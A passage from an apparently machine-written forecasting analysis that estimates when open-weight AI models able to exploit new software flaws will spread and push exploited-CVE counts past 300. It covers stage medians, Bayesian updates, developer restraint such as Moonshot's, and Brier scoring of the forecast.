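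| Stage | Median if it is fast | Median if it is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 months | 18 months |
| Packaging | 13 months | 18 months |
| Adoption | 12 months | 22 months |

Adoption matters most, because its fast and slow values differ by ten months. It is also one of the stages with the least data, while researchers have mostly measured access. A record of how many groups took up each of the last twenty attack tools, including the tools that failed, would narrow the forecast more than another careful estimate of the open-weight lag.

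The meaning of "adequate" can matter just as much. The end event requires quick attacks on new flaws, and attackers may not need a model as good as GPT-6 Astra for that. GLM-5.3 might be enough, given its success against Firefox in Epoch AI's test. If it is, the access stage ended in late August 2026. The median for the rest of the chain is eight months, so the forecast would move from December 2027 to late April 2027.

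The model's failure against Chrome and the need for someone to open a malicious page are both reasons for doubt. VulnCheck's count mostly concerns websites, network devices and other systems that attackers can reach directly, and no comparable test covers them.

Open-weight developers could also delay access for longer than any measured lag. Moonshot AI removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aims not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". China has also proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

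Moonshot's promise is narrower than it sounds. If closed models set the absolute frontier, Moonshot could release an open model that matches GPT-6 Astra some months later without extending that frontier. Other people could also train the downloaded weights further on hacking tasks. Even if Moonshot withheld a model, a single developer with a different policy could make the same ability available to everyone by releasing open weights.

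If restraint does spread, the slow end of the forecast moves most. Raising the slow value for access from 10 months to 18 moves the median only from 15 months to 17, but it moves the top of the interval from 23 to 29. In the calculation with constant rates, halving the rate of open release to 1/12 per month raises the average wait from 3.4 to 4.8 months and lowers the chance of access within six months from 83% to 71%.

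### Changing the forecast as evidence arrives

Some evidence would show how long a stage took. AISI expects to test frontier models from other laboratories. If it reports that an open-weight model released in early January 2027 has solved Zero Energy, the access stage took four months, and the median for the end event becomes 12 months, or September 2027. A forecaster should use the weights' release date, not the date of the report. If there is still no such model in early May 2027, that rules out the fast and middle values for access, and the median moves to at least 18 months.

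Other evidence only changes how plausible an assumption is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the idea that GLM-5.3 is already adequate. Mixing that case with the main one gives a median of 14 months. VulnCheck then reports its count for the second half of 2026. The forecaster thinks a count above 250 has a 30% chance if GLM-5.3 is adequate and a 10% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a count above 250 raises the 30% to

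(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 56%,

and the median falls to 12 months. A count of 250 or less lowers the 30% only to 25%, and the median stays at 14. A quiet half-year is weak evidence here, because the forecaster expected one either way.

It helps to write such probabilities down before the count comes out, because afterwards it is easy to decide that one expected a high count, or that a low one came too early to matter.

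A second report of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks should change this forecast very little, unless it describes attackers exploiting new flaws. Reports that attackers' agents are writing their own exploits should change it more, especially if several unconnected groups are involved and investigators can name the models.

### Scoring it

The forecast needs a probability for each half-year so that it can be scored. VulnCheck's count covers six months, so the example assumes that the count will pass 300 only if the faster pace was already in place when the half-year began. The example also keeps the 30% chance that the ability never has this effect.

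Something else could also push the count over 300. VulnCheck has grouped exploited CVEs into 13 half-years since the start of 2020, and it describes one large jump, in 2024, which it links to the way WordPress flaws get CVEs. One jump in 13 half-years suggests a chance of about 8% per half-year, and the example uses 10% because other AI abilities are also spreading. Ordinary growth might also be enough eventually, since a count of 200 that grew by 10% every half-year would pass 300 in late 2028.

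| Count passes 300 by the end of | Because of this ability | For any reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0% | 10% |
| June 2027 | 0% | 19% |
| December 2027 | 9% | 34% |
| June 2028 | 38% | 59% |
| December 2028 | 61% | 77% |
| June 2029 | 70% | 84% |

Only the last column can be scored, because the count doesn't show why it rose. A forecaster can average the Brier scores for the six dates. If the count first passes 300 in the first half of 2028, the average is 0.07. If it passes 300 in the second half of 2026, the average is 0.36, and if it has not done so by June 2029, the average is 0.30. Both of these are worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every date would score.

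All six scores depend on a single event, so a good average could easily be luck. Scoring each stage separately gives the forecaster more evidence. The access range implies a 10% chance that an open-weight model equal to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy will be released by early January 2027, a 50% chance by early March and a 90% chance by early July. If July passes without one, the access range was probably wrong, and the forecaster will know this long before the first half-year in which the end event was likely.
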